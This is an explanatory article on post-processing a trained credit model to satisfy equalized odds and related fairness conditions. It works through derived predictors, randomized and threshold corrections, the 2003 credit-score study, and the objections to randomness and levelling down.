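# Correcting a trained predictor to remove dependence on a protected attribute, and when the correction makes it useless

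## What it means to correct a predictor after training

Post hoc correction, or post-processing, adjusts a trained predictive model's output to meet a fairness condition, without retraining the model. The condition limits how predictions about people may depend on a protected attribute, such as race or sex. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced the standard form of the method, and the condition it enforces, equalized odds, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues gave the first proof that the method can fail in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), with an example in which the correction makes an accurate predictor no better than a coin flip.

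A lender has a model that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. The lender runs the model on 2,000 past borrowers whose outcomes it already knows, and finds that the error rates differ between two groups. It often lacks the means to train a new model with a fairness condition built into the fitting. Narla (2026) points out in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that a vendor may own the model and retrain it on its own schedule. The lender may also receive predictions through an interface, without being able to see how the model was built. Ferrara (2026) adds in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that retraining is expensive, but warns that changing outputs from the outside often damages the quality of the model.

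Y is the outcome, 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if the borrower defaults. A is the protected attribute, here 0 or 1 for the two groups. X is everything else in the applicant's file, such as income and credit history. The base predictor is the trained model before any correction. Its output, Ŷ, may be a yes-or-no decision or a score that the lender compares with a cutoff.

### Error rates by group

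Suppose the output is a decision and the test comes out like this, with 1,000 borrowers in each group.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves | 560 | 480 |
| Repaid, model refuses | 240 | 120 |
| Defaulted, model approves | 40 | 120 |
| Defaulted, model refuses | 160 | 280 |
| True positive rate | 70% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 30% |
| Share approved | 60% | 60% |

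The true positive rate is the share of actual repayers whom the model approves: 560 out of 800 in group 0. The false positive rate is the share of actual defaulters whom it approves, 40 out of 200 in the same group. A predictor satisfies equalized odds if Ŷ is independent of A given Y. For yes-or-no decisions this means that both rates are equal across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

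Informally, once you know whether somebody repaid, you should learn nothing more about their group from the model's decision. The lender's model violates this condition for both values of y. It rejects 30% of the good borrowers in group 0 and only 20% of those in group 1, and it also approves a larger share of defaulters in group 1 than in group 0.

Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that covers only people with Y = 1. It requires equal true positive rates but not equal false positive rates. If the model approved 80% of repayers in both groups and its false positive rates stayed at 20% and 30%, it would satisfy equal opportunity but violate equalized odds. Many credit models predict default, so a "positive" is a bad borrower, and false positives and false negatives swap places. This is a frequent source of confusion, according to the chapter *Classification* in the textbook by Barocas,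 Hardt and Narayanan.

The last row of the table covers a third, older condition, demographic parity, which requires the decision to be independent of A: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). The lender's model satisfies it exactly, approving 60% of each group, but treats good borrowers in the two groups differently. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, raise two objections to demographic parity. The first is that it allows this kind of unequal treatment, since a lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still pass if the approval rates matched. The second is that it can rule out a perfect predictor. In the table, 80% of group 0 repaid and 60% of group 1, so a model that approved exactly the people who repay would fail demographic parity by 20 points. Equalized odds always permits a perfect predictor. It also permits unequal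 approval rates. A model that approved 75% of repayers and 25% of defaulters in each group would satisfy equalized odds while approving 65% of group 0 and 55% of group 1.

Critics of equalized odds object that when groups repay at different rates, the most accurate predictor will generally have different error rates in each, so forcing the rates to be equal makes predictions worse for some group than they could have been. *Classification* reports this objection and answers that the condition draws attention to who is harmed by the mistakes. Hardt and colleagues argue from incentives: under equalized odds, a lender that predicts badly for one group loses money on everyone, and so has a reason to collect better data about that group. They see a violation as a reason to look closer and do not treat meeting the condition as proof of fairness. Equal error rates are also worth little if Y, the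 recorded outcome they are measured against, is itself biased.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

The simplest approach is to drop A from the model's inputs. This guarantees none of the three conditions, partly because other features can reveal A. Hardt and colleagues call such features redundant encodings. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples in lending, and notes that a single revealing value can be enough. If a feature is 0 for everyone outside a group and 1 for some people inside it, a flexible model can single those people out.

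Features can together identify a person's group even if each one is only weakly related to it. Suppose that two groups are the same size and that each feature follows a bell curve of the same width in both, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The best guess of the group from one such feature is right 54% of the time. With n independent features of this kind, the best guess is right with probability Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability is 84% for 100 features and about 98% for 400. *Classification* gives browsing history as a realistic case, since a long list of website visits reveals a lot about a person's sex even though any one visit reveals little.

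Real credit files vary in how much they reveal about gender. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) predicted gender from the other features of a Taiwanese credit data set with an AUC of 0.65. (AUC is the chance that the prediction ranks a random member of one gender above a random member of the other; 0.5 is no better than guessing.) INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* reports that researchers could predict gender with up to 91% accuracy from the much richer files of a global online lender.

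Even when the data contains no proxies for gender, a model that cannot see gender can treat men and women unequally, because the same feature can mean different things in different groups. The INSEAD article gives an example in which women with three years of work experience repay as reliably as men with five, men with three years do not, and most past borrowers are men. A model that cannot see gender learns the pattern that fits men, requires five years of experience, and rejects creditworthy women with three, which lowers the women's true positive rate. In the simulations behind the article, removing gender increased measured discrimination by a factor of nearly 2.8. That figure is based on the share of approved applicants who go on to repay, so it does not carry over directly to equalized odds, but it does show that removing gender can make discrimination worse.

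*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem at a working lender. It audited 79,251 personal loans from a US platform whose underwriting model excludes race and gender. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Because the platform withheld its risk score, Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same inputs. They attribute the gaps to risk estimates that are too high for women and too low for Black borrowers. Adding race and gender to the model would correct the estimates but violate US fair lending law. The audit examined profit and the accuracy of risk estimates, and did not compare true and false positive rates.

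Deleting A also does not fix poor data quality. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise*, estimate that if credit scores in the US mortgage market were equally precise for all groups, the gap in approval rates for disadvantaged groups would shrink by about half. A score that is noisier for one group will produce more mistakes for that group whether or not the model takes A as an input.

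### What a correction may use

If blindness does not work, the lender can instead use A openly to undo the disparity, through a derived predictor. Hardt and colleagues define this as a predictor Ỹ that depends only on the base predictor's output and A, possibly with some added randomness. Given that output and A, Ỹ is independent of the applicant's features X, so the correction cannot distinguish between two people in the same group who received the same output from the base predictor.

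To build the correction, the lender needs the joint distribution of output, A and Y, meaning how often each combination of their values occurs. For yes-or-no decisions and two groups there are eight combinations, which are the eight counts in the table above. An outsider could work out the best correction from that table without seeing the model or any loan files. To apply the correction to a new applicant, the lender needs only the output and A, not Y, which isn't known yet.

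These requirements are harder to meet in practice than in theory. The counts are estimates from a sample, and the lender has outcomes only for people who received loans. Getting A for every new applicant is harder still, because protected attributes are rarely on record in lending, as Sharma notes, and lenders usually impute them. The platform that Coots and colleagues studied inferred race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names.

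The correction also raises a legal difficulty. The documentation of Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit that implements the 2016 method, states that the protected attribute must be available at deployment. It warns that applying separate rules to separate groups might count as direct discrimination under EU law or as disparate treatment under US law, which means deciding by the protected attribute itself. The other main theory of liability in the US, disparate impact, covers practices that look neutral but have unequal results. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalized a rule, effective that July, that removes the provisions supporting disparate-impact liability from its equal credit regulation, as the law firm Orrick reports in *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). A US lender therefore has less legal reason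 than before to correct a model with unequal results, while the legal objection to using A in individual decisions seems unchanged.

Some correction that satisfies equalized odds always exists, because the lender can fall back on a trivial predictor. A trivial predictor ignores everything about the applicant, so its output carries no information about Y. It approves each person with the same probability p, which is 1 if it approves everyone and 0 if it refuses everyone. The true positive rate and the false positive rate are then both p in both groups, so equalized odds holds. The important question is therefore how much accuracy remains after the correction.

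A base predictor can be only slightly more accurate than a trivial one. The lender's model is right about 1,480 of the 2,000 borrowers, or 74%, while approving everybody would be right about the 1,400 who repaid, or 70%. A correction that lowered accuracy by more than four points would therefore make the model less accurate than approving everybody. If exactly half of the people have Y = 1, every trivial predictor is right half of the time, so a base predictor with 74% accuracy could lose more accuracy before a trivial predictor matched it.

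### A decision or a probability

How much survives depends heavily on the form of the output. Imagine a predictor with perfect statistical knowledge of the population, which knows for every file x and group a what fraction of such people repay:

r(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a).

The Bayes optimal score is a probability, and of all possible scores it has the smallest average squared distance from the outcome. Nobody can build it exactly from a finite sample, but it is a benchmark for the best prediction the features could support.

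The Bayes optimal classifier is the yes-or-no rule with the lowest possible error. For an applicant with score r, approving is a mistake with probability 1 − r and refusing is a mistake with probability r, so the rule approves when r is above 1/2. If one mistake is worse than the other, the cutoff moves. A lender that loses c times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one should approve when r exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 0.8 for c = 4.

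The score and the classifier give the same decisions, but the score is more useful for correcting those decisions afterwards. Suppose one applicant has r = 0.51 and another has r = 0.99, so the classifier returns "yes" for both. Someone who has to approve fewer people in their group can use the scores to raise that group's cutoff and drop the doubtful applicant first. With only the two yeses, they have to treat both applicants alike. Hardt and colleagues proved that correcting the Bayes optimal score gives the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalized odds, among all predictors computed from X and A. Their proof does not cover correcting the Bayes optimal classifier, and the first counterexample from Woodworth and colleagues starts from this gap.

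## Correcting a yes-or-no predictor with coin flips

When a model returns only a yes or a no and there are two groups, a derived predictor distinguishes four kinds of applicant, by group and by the model's answer. The correction consists of four probabilities, because the lender chooses how often the final answer is "yes" for each kind.

The lender keeps a "yes" with probability k₀ in group 0 and k₁ in group 1, and changes a "no" to a "yes" with probability u₀ in group 0 and u₁ in group 1. Setting k = 1 and u = 0 in both groups leaves the model's predictions unchanged. If a probability is strictly between 0 and 1, the lender tosses a biased coin for each applicant in that group with that prediction.

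### The points each group can reach

Suppose the model has false positive rate f and true positive rate t in some group. A share f of the group's defaulters get a "yes" from the model and keep it with probability k. The other 1 − f get a "no", which becomes a "yes" with probability u. The same reasoning applies to repayers, with t in place of f, so the corrected rates are:

new false positive rate = k·f + u·(1 − f)

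new true positive rate = k·t + u·(1 − t)

Each group can be plotted as a point (f, t), with its false positive rate f on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate t on the vertical axis. Four corrections need no coin flips. Keeping every answer leaves the group at (f, t), refusing everybody moves it to (0, 0), and approving everybody moves it to (1, 1). Reversing every answer moves it to (1 − f, 1 − t), the reflection of (f, t) through the center of the plot.

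The lender can reach points between these corners by flipping a weighted coin to choose between rules. If the lender follows one rule 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, the group lands 30% of the way along the line from the first rule's point to the second's. Hardt and colleagues prove that derived predictors can reach every point of the quadrilateral with these four corners, and no others. Chen (2021) adds in the lecture notes *Algorithmic fairness* that each point comes from exactly one pair of values for k and u, as long as t and f differ.

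The area of the quadrilateral is the difference between t and f, so a more informative model gives the lender more options. If t equals f, the quadrilateral shrinks to the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which contains only trivial predictors.

Equalized odds requires both groups to end up at the same point, so that point must lie in both shapes. The corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) are always in both. The lender wants the shared point with the fewest errors. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) still uses this picture, describing a method that searches over the reachable rates directly instead of over decision rules.

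### The linear program

To find the best point by calculation, start from refusing everybody. That is a mistake about every repayer, so the error rate is P(Y = 1). Now raise the chance of a final "yes" for one of the four kinds of applicant. This adds errors on the defaulters of that kind and removes errors on the repayers. The net effect per unit of probability, for applicants with base answer ŷ in group a, is

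c(ŷ, a) = P(Y = 0, Ŷ = ŷ, A = a) − P(Y = 1, Ŷ = ŷ, A = a).

The lender then has to solve this problem, which Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, write out in an equivalent form:

minimize P(Y = 1) + c(1, 0)·k₀ + c(0, 0)·u₀ + c(1, 1)·k₁ + c(0, 1)·u₁

subject to

k₀f₀ + u₀(1 − f₀) = k₁f₁ + u₁(1 − f₁)

k₀t₀ + u₀(1 − t₀) = k₁t₁ + u₁(1 − t₁)

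and all four probabilities between 0 and 1.

The first equation makes the false positive rates equal, and the second does the same for the true positive rates. Since the unknowns are only multiplied by constants and added, this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. If a bad loan costs more than a missed good one, the lender weights the two kinds of error differently, and the problem stays linear.

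A linear program with a bounded region always has a solution at one of the region's corners. This program has four unknowns and two equations, so at a corner at least two of the unknowns are 0 or 1. An unknown that is 0 or 1 doesn't require a coin, so the lender needs at most two coins.

There can be more than one best solution. Awasthi and colleagues point out that if exactly half of the people are positive, the lender can add the same constant to all four probabilities without changing the error, as long as they all stay between 0 and 1.

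### A worked example

In this example, two groups are the same size, and half the people in each repay. The model approves 10% of defaulters and 50% of repayers in group 0, which puts that group at (0.1, 0.5). In group 1 it approves 30% of defaulters and 90% of repayers, which puts that group at (0.3, 0.9).

With half of each group positive, the error rate is (f + 1 − t)/2, so the best shared point is the one that lies highest above the diagonal. Only the upper edges of the two shapes matter. Group 1's edge rises from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.9) with slope 3. Group 0's rises with slope 5 to (0.1, 0.5) and then flattens to a slope of 5/9 on its way to (1, 1). The edges cross where

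3f = 0.5 + (5/9)(f − 0.1),

which gives f = 2/11 and t = 6/11. To the left of the crossing, group 1's edge is the limit, and it climbs faster than the diagonal. To the right, group 0's edge is the limit, and it climbs more slowly than the diagonal. The crossing is therefore the best point.

For group 1, it lies 20/33 of the way from (0, 0) to the group's own point. The lender keeps each "yes" with probability 20/33 and upgrades nobody. For group 0, it lies 1/11 of the way from the group's own point to (1, 1), so the lender keeps every "yes" and turns each "no" into a "yes" with probability 1/11. With 1,100 repayers and 1,100 defaulters in each group, the expected results are:

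| | Group 0 before | Group 0 after | Group 1 before | Group 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 550 | 600 | 990 | 600 |
| Defaulters approved | 110 | 200 | 330 | 200 |
| Error rate | 30% | 31.8% | 20% | 31.8% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 83% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Refused applicants who default | 64% | 64% | 87.5% | 64% |

The correction increases errors in both groups. Group 1 loses accuracy because the model was more accurate there to begin with. Group 0 also loses accuracy because its point lies outside group 1's shape. If the point lay inside, the correction would bring group 1 down to group 0's level and leave group 0 unchanged. A "yes" in group 0 is right 83% of the time, but coin flips can't make a "yes" in group 1 right more than 75% of the time.

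The last two rows of the table show that the corrected predictor combines the model's less reliable "yes", from group 1, with its less reliable "no", from group 0, so it is worse than the model was in either group. Tang and Zhang (2022) note in *Attainability and Optimality* that the corrected predictor performs no better than the base predictor did in its weakest group, and often performs worse.

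The correction raises the approval rate for group 0's repayers from 50% to 54.5%, but it results in 50 more loans to repayers and 90 more to defaulters.

Equal opportunity, the weaker condition, hardly helps in this example. The best correction leaves group 0's predictions unchanged, but the lender still has to randomize in group 1, keeping each "yes" with probability 5/9. The error rates are 30% and 33.3%, so the average falls only from 31.8% to 31.7%.

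### Why randomness is usually needed

Without coin flips, each group can reach only the four corners of its shape. The two groups share a useful corner only if their points coincide or are mirror images of each other, which would be very unlikely in real data.

This restriction comes from using only the model's answer and the group. A rule that also read the applicant's file would have more options, and Tang and Zhang's Theorem 4 covers such rules. It concerns deterministic classifiers, which always give the same answer for the same features and group. It assumes that every combination of group and outcome occurs, that A and Y are related but A does not settle Y, and that X carries some information about Y. Such a classifier then satisfies equalized odds if and only if two conditions hold:

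1. Each possible answer occurs in every group.
2. Take all the feature values that receive a given answer in one group, and add up how common they are among the people of that group with a given outcome. The total must be the same in every group, for each answer and each outcome.

A classifier that approves everyone satisfies equalized odds but fails condition 1, so the theorem applies only to classifiers that are not constant. Condition 2 is equalized odds written in terms of feature values. This form shows that a deterministic rule must select a set of files in each group so that the totals match across groups for both repayers and defaulters.

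Tang and Zhang illustrate this with a single yes-or-no feature, X. In one population, X = 1 for 30% of the negatives and 80% of the positives in group 0, and for 70% and 20% in group 1. Approving people with X = 1 in group 0 and people with X = 0 in group 1 approves 30% of the negatives and 80% of the positives in both groups, so a deterministic solution exists. If group 0's figures are instead 40% and 60%, a deterministic rule that uses X can only give group 0 approval rates of (40%, 60%) or (60%, 40%), while group 1's options are still (30%, 80%) and (70%, 20%). None of these pairs match, so the only deterministic solutions are to approve everyone or approve no one.

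The paper also tests two existing methods on simulated data from the second population. A deterministic method was right 55% of the time and left a gap of 0.34 between the groups' rates, while a randomized method was right 54% of the time and left a gap of 0.03. Neither was much more accurate than a coin flip. The methods differ in more than their use of randomness, so randomness may not account for all of the difference in the gap.

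When features vary continuously, so that no exact file has a positive probability, Lyapunov's theorem on the possible values of measures implies that for any randomized rule, some deterministic rule has the same error rates. Tang and Zhang's conclusion that deterministic classifiers cannot in general attain equalized odds is therefore too strong for such features. But the deterministic rule may use an irrelevant detail, such as the last digits of an applicant's income, in place of a coin flip. It also needs the applicant's file, which an outsider correcting someone else's model may not have.

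Coin flips make a useful correction possible much more often. Tang and Zhang prove that a non-trivial correction always exists if the base predictor is informative, although their proof assumes that it is informative within every group.

### The objection to deciding by coin

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that randomized correction has become a standard way to equalize error rates. With this method, two applicants in the same group with identical files can get different answers. In the worked example, the outcome depends on a coin toss for 2,860 of the 4,400 applicants, and the toss reverses the model's answer for about 660 of them. A repayer in group 1 whom the model approved has a 39% chance of being denied the loan at random.

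In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) expect most practitioners to object to this kind of randomness, especially in health care and criminal justice. They were writing about their own method, which withholds the model's prediction for randomly chosen people, but the objection applies equally to coin flips.

Coin flips also give rejected people a reason to try again. Tang and Zhang describe a loan applicant who asks the bank to rerun the model until it approves. With the probabilities above, an applicant in group 0 whom the model refuses has a 61% chance of at least one "yes" in ten attempts. If everyone kept trying, the bank would eventually approve all of group 0 and everyone in group 1 whom the model had approved. Those decisions would be further from equalized odds than the uncorrected model's.

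The lender can stop this by tossing the coin once and storing the result, or by replacing the coin with a fixed rule, such as giving each applicant the more likely answer. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) uses this rule in settings that require a deterministic classifier, accepting some possible loss of accuracy or fairness. The rule works there because the randomized classifier is already nearly deterministic. In the worked example it would be useless, because 20/33 rounds up to 1 and 1/11 rounds down to 0, which restores the original model.

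Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, study how closely a fixed rule can imitate a randomized one. Their procedure computes a pseudo-random cutoff from each file and approves the applicant if the intended chance of approval is at least that cutoff. The same file always gets the same answer, and over many varied files the approval rates come out close to the intended ones. But two nearly identical files can get unrelated cutoffs. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove that in some cases the randomized classifier treats similar people similarly, while its fixed version gives any two of them different answers about half the time.

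Wu and colleagues also consider drawing one random cutoff and using it for everybody. This fully preserves similar treatment of similar people, but the error rates can miss their targets badly. With the numbers above, the cutoff has a 17/33 probability of falling between 1/11 and 20/33, which restores the original model. A lower cutoff approves all of group 0, and a higher one refuses all of group 1. Equalized odds holds on average over the possible cutoffs, but no single cutoff satisfies it. The paper's own procedure is a compromise in which similar files tend to share a cutoff. It keeps the approval rates close to their targets with only a modest loss of similar treatment, but it requires a measure of how similar two people are.

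Randomness can also help a predictor treat similar people alike. A sharp cutoff can approve one applicant and reject another who is almost identical. If the chance of approval rises gradually instead, the two get nearly the same chance. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) uses randomized classifiers for this reason. On this view, fairness depends on how the coin's bias varies from one applicant to the next.

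*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) applies that idea to the correction of scores, where the usual method sets two cutoffs for each group and flips a coin with the same odds for everyone in the group who scores between them. In the paper's loan example, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of approval, although the applicant at 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant at 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one at 25. The coin's odds also depend on group, so only black applicants can have a 97.2% chance of approval and only white applicants can have a 50% chance.

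They propose replacing the flat stretch between the cutoffs with a curve that rises continuously from 0 to 1, and choosing the cutoffs and the curve so that equalized odds still holds. The applicant at 49.5 then has between 2.6 and 5.25 times the chance of the applicant at 25, depending on the curve. In the loan data, accuracy changed by at most 0.016 percentage points in any of the groups reported. Most groups could be predicted more accurately than the shared point requires, because that point lies inside their shape, and a point inside can be reached in many ways.

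The repair is incomplete. Some curves are still steep, and in one version a one-point difference in credit score changes a black applicant's chance of approval by up to 42 percentage points. Hispanic applicants, whose scores were the least informative at the chosen point, get no curve and so no intermediate odds of approval. They keep a single cutoff at 30, with the same abrupt jump that Small and colleagues set out to remove.

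The outcomes also remain random, so two people with the same score can still get different answers, and an applicant can still gain by asking again. The method works only if the model returns a score that can be smoothed, rather than just "yes" or "no".

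## Correcting a credit score with separate thresholds

If the lender can see the score behind each yes or no, it can move the cutoff instead of overturning answers at random, and the correction costs less accuracy. Suppose the model in the worked example computes a score between 300 and 850 and approves everybody above 650. That cutoff produces the rates used so far, and other cutoffs produce other rates:

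| Cutoff | Group 0, defaulters approved | Group 0, repayers approved | Group 1, defaulters approved | Group 1, repayers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 5% | 27% | 10% | 60% |
| 650 | 10% | 50% | 30% | 90% |
| 600 | 30% | 80% | 50% | 100% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that any cutoff between two of these gives rates on the straight line between them.

### One curve for each group

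A group's ROC curve shows its false and true positive rates at every possible cutoff. For a score R and a cutoff s, group a sits at the point

C_a(s) = (P(R > s | A = a, Y = 0), P(R > s | A = a, Y = 1)).

The curve starts at (0, 0), where the cutoff is so high that nobody passes, and ends at (1, 1), where everybody does. The better the score separates a group's repayers from its defaulters, the closer the group's curve comes to the top left corner. If the groups' curves agree at every cutoff, the score satisfies equalized odds, and so does any decision the lender makes by applying the same cutoff to every group.

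The lender can also reach points below a curve by choosing at random between two cutoffs, which again puts the group on the straight line between their two points. Each group's region is therefore bounded by the diagonal below and by its curve above, with straight lines bridging any dents in the curve. Hardt and colleagues leave out everything under the diagonal because rules there do worse than guessing.

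Equalized odds again requires a point that all the regions share. At each false positive rate, the lowest of the groups' upper edges gives the highest true positive rate that every group can reach. These points form the lower envelope of the edges. The best point must lie on it, whatever the two kinds of mistake cost, because approving more repayers without approving more defaulters is always an improvement. The edges are now curves, so the linear program for yes-or-no answers doesn't apply, but a numerical search finds the best point quickly.

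In the example, group 0's curve runs below group 1's throughout, so the best shared point is the one on group 0's curve highest above the diagonal. This point is (0.3, 0.8), which group 0 reaches with a plain cutoff of 600.

The lender must bring group 1 down to the same point, which no single cutoff can reach because it lies below the group's curve. Instead, the lender can approve everyone in group 1 who scores above 700, refuse everyone below 600, and toss a fair coin for each person in between. This approves 80% of repayers (60% plus half of the next 40%) and 30% of defaulters (10% plus half of the next 40%). Both groups then have an error rate of 25%, compared with 31.8% when the lender had only the yes-or-no answers.

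Some scores can satisfy equalized odds without randomization. If group 1's scores were distributed exactly like group 0's but 40 points higher, among both repayers and defaulters, the two groups would have the same ROC curve but reach each point on it at different cutoffs. Setting group 1's cutoff 40 points higher than group 0's would then satisfy equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching". If the curves only cross, the fixed cutoffs at the crossing also satisfy equalized odds, but they may lead to poor lending decisions.

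### Why equal opportunity needs no coin

Equal opportunity requires the groups to have the same true positive rate, which is the height in the plot, but lets their false positive rates differ. A continuous curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through every height, so each group has a fixed cutoff that gives whatever true positive rate the lender picks. A score with only a few distinct values skips some heights, so the lender may still need to choose randomly between cutoffs.

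The lender still has to choose the true positive rate. The cost of lending is a convex function of this rate, so it falls to a minimum and then rises. The lender can therefore find the minimum by trying two rates, discarding the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeating.

In the example the best height is 80%. Group 0 again gets a cutoff of 600. Group 1 gets one between 650 and 700, which lets through 23% of its defaulters, where equalized odds would let through 30%. These are the resulting error rates:

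| Policy | Group 0 | Group 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff of 650 for everybody | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| The most accurate cutoff for each group | 25% | 20% | 22.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 25% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Equalized odds | 25% | 25% | 25% |

### The 2003 credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tried these policies on 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, which they took from a Federal Reserve report to Congress. They treated these as FICO scores, the standard US measure of creditworthiness. The protected attribute was race, recorded as Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic or black. People counted as in default if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months. The calculation needed only aggregate data: the distribution of scores in each group, the share of people at each score who did not default, and the size of each group.

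US lenders commonly required a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan, and that score corresponded to a default rate of 18%. Hardt and colleagues therefore assume that their hypothetical lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting, so a bad loan costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a missed good one. The 18% rate counts default on any account, while the rate for one particular new loan was only about 2% at the same score. They chose the broader measure because it brings out the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds.

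| Policy | How the lender sets its cutoffs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, at the score where 82% of that group do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One cutoff, at the score where 82% of all people do not default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of non-defaulters qualifies in every group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The same share of non-defaulters, and the same share of defaulters, qualifies in every group | 80.2% |
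| Demographic parity | The same share of each group qualifies | 69.8% |

In each group, many pairs of cutoffs would have satisfied equalized odds, and Hardt and colleagues picked the pair with the fewest people between the two cutoffs.

The race-blind lender earned almost as much as the one that maximized profit. Under both policies, black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than white people who would not. Demographic parity reversed the gap, so that white people who would not default had the harder time.

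The score was most accurate for white people, and the curves of the other three groups all ran lower. A lower curve means that the score is worse at telling apart those in the group who will default and those who won't, not that more of them default.

That difference in accuracy explains why equalized odds cost the lender 19.8% of the maximum profit and equal opportunity only 7.2%. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of non-defaulters in every group, but it still allows the lender to use the score's full accuracy among white applicants to screen out defaulters. Equalized odds forbids this, because white defaulters would then be approved less often than defaulters in groups the score predicts badly. The lender has to approve more white defaulters or refuse more white non-defaulters until the rates match. White people were the majority, so the loss fell on most of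 the lender's business, and each additional bad loan cancelled the gain from 4.6 good ones.

The lender also became more cautious under equalized odds, and loans became slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of every race. The percentages depend on the assumed break-even point, and a more accurate score would reduce them.

### The incentive to predict better

Hardt and colleagues regard the lender's lost profit as partly intended. A lender that only maximizes profit has little reason to learn how to assess a small group. It sets a high cutoff for people it cannot tell apart, and the creditworthy among them go without loans, even though the lender can improve the score and they cannot. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both shift the burden of bad prediction to the lender. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds gives a much stronger incentive to improve the score, because the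 profit lost to poor predictions about a group no longer shrinks with the group's size.

Suppose group 0 in the example makes up only 5% of applicants, and the lender is considering buying data that would raise group 0's curve to the level of group 1's. If the lender may choose the most accurate cutoff for each group, the data lowers group 0's error rate by five percentage points and the overall error rate by 0.25 points. Under equalized odds, it lowers the error rate for both groups from 25% to 20%, an overall reduction twenty times as large. This gives the lender a much stronger incentive to buy the data, but also an incentive to avoid applicants from group 0. A lender that attracted none would also reduce its error rate to 20%, and nothing in the definition of equalized odds discourages this.

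Some fairness metrics can discourage developers from collecting data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that a metric should never do this, and finds that one by Kearns and colleagues probably does. That metric multiplies a group's disparity by the group's share of the data, so gathering more data on a minority makes the model look less fair. Equalized odds does not weight disparities by a group's share of the data.

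A strong incentive to predict better helps only if the lender can do so, which may be hard in US credit. Blattner and Nelson linked the credit reports of 50 million people to data on their mortgages and backgrounds. A widely used credit score's AUC for predicting default was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Training a separate model for each group or giving the disadvantaged groups more weight in training barely narrowed the gap, even with machine learning models that used hundreds of features. About half of the gap came from the contents of the credit files, such as few loans or a short history.

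A lender therefore cannot fix the problem with better modeling, because the files lack the information it needs. People acquire a longer file mainly by getting credit, and Blattner and Nelson describe a loop in which unequal access to loans produces unequal files later. Equalized odds could make this loop worse if it makes lenders as cautious as it did in the 2003 study. Part of the remaining gap may also reflect real differences in how predictable people are, which buying more data would not remove.

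The 2003 study treats default rates as fixed, which leaves out borrowers' incentives. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* models behavior such as compliance or repayment as a choice that depends on what the decision is worth. In its design, the institution first equalizes both error rates across groups with a randomized correction. It then adjusts the stakes, such as the size of a fine or a benefit, until people in the two groups behave alike. A positive decision then carries the same information in both groups, which equalized odds alone does not guarantee. But the same decision may have different consequences for members of different groups. The result is mathematical, and a lender would need to know how people respond to the stakes to use it.

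### The levelling-down objection

Critics reply that the correction achieves equality by making people in the better-predicted groups worse off. Moral philosophers call this levelling down. The objection to it, which goes back to Derek Parfit, is that reducing inequality is not worthwhile if all it does is make the better-off worse off. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) make the fullest case against levelling down in machine learning. They argue that many fairness methods reach parity by degrading performance. For example, if a cancer screening system misses more cancers in one group, a developer can equalize the rates by having it miss more cancers in the other.

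The lending example fits this description. Moving from the most accurate cutoff for each group to equalized odds leaves group 0's results unchanged and raises group 1's error rate from 20% to 25%. The lender rejects 100 more of every 1,000 repayers in group 1 without rejecting any more defaulters. Equal opportunity rejects the same 100 repayers, but it also rejects 67 more of every 1,000 defaulters.

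Pleiss and colleagues raise the same objection to their own method, which equalizes a chosen measure of error across groups while keeping each group's scores calibrated, so that a predicted 60% means a 60% chance in every group. They show that any method that does both must make the predictor strictly worse for one of the groups.

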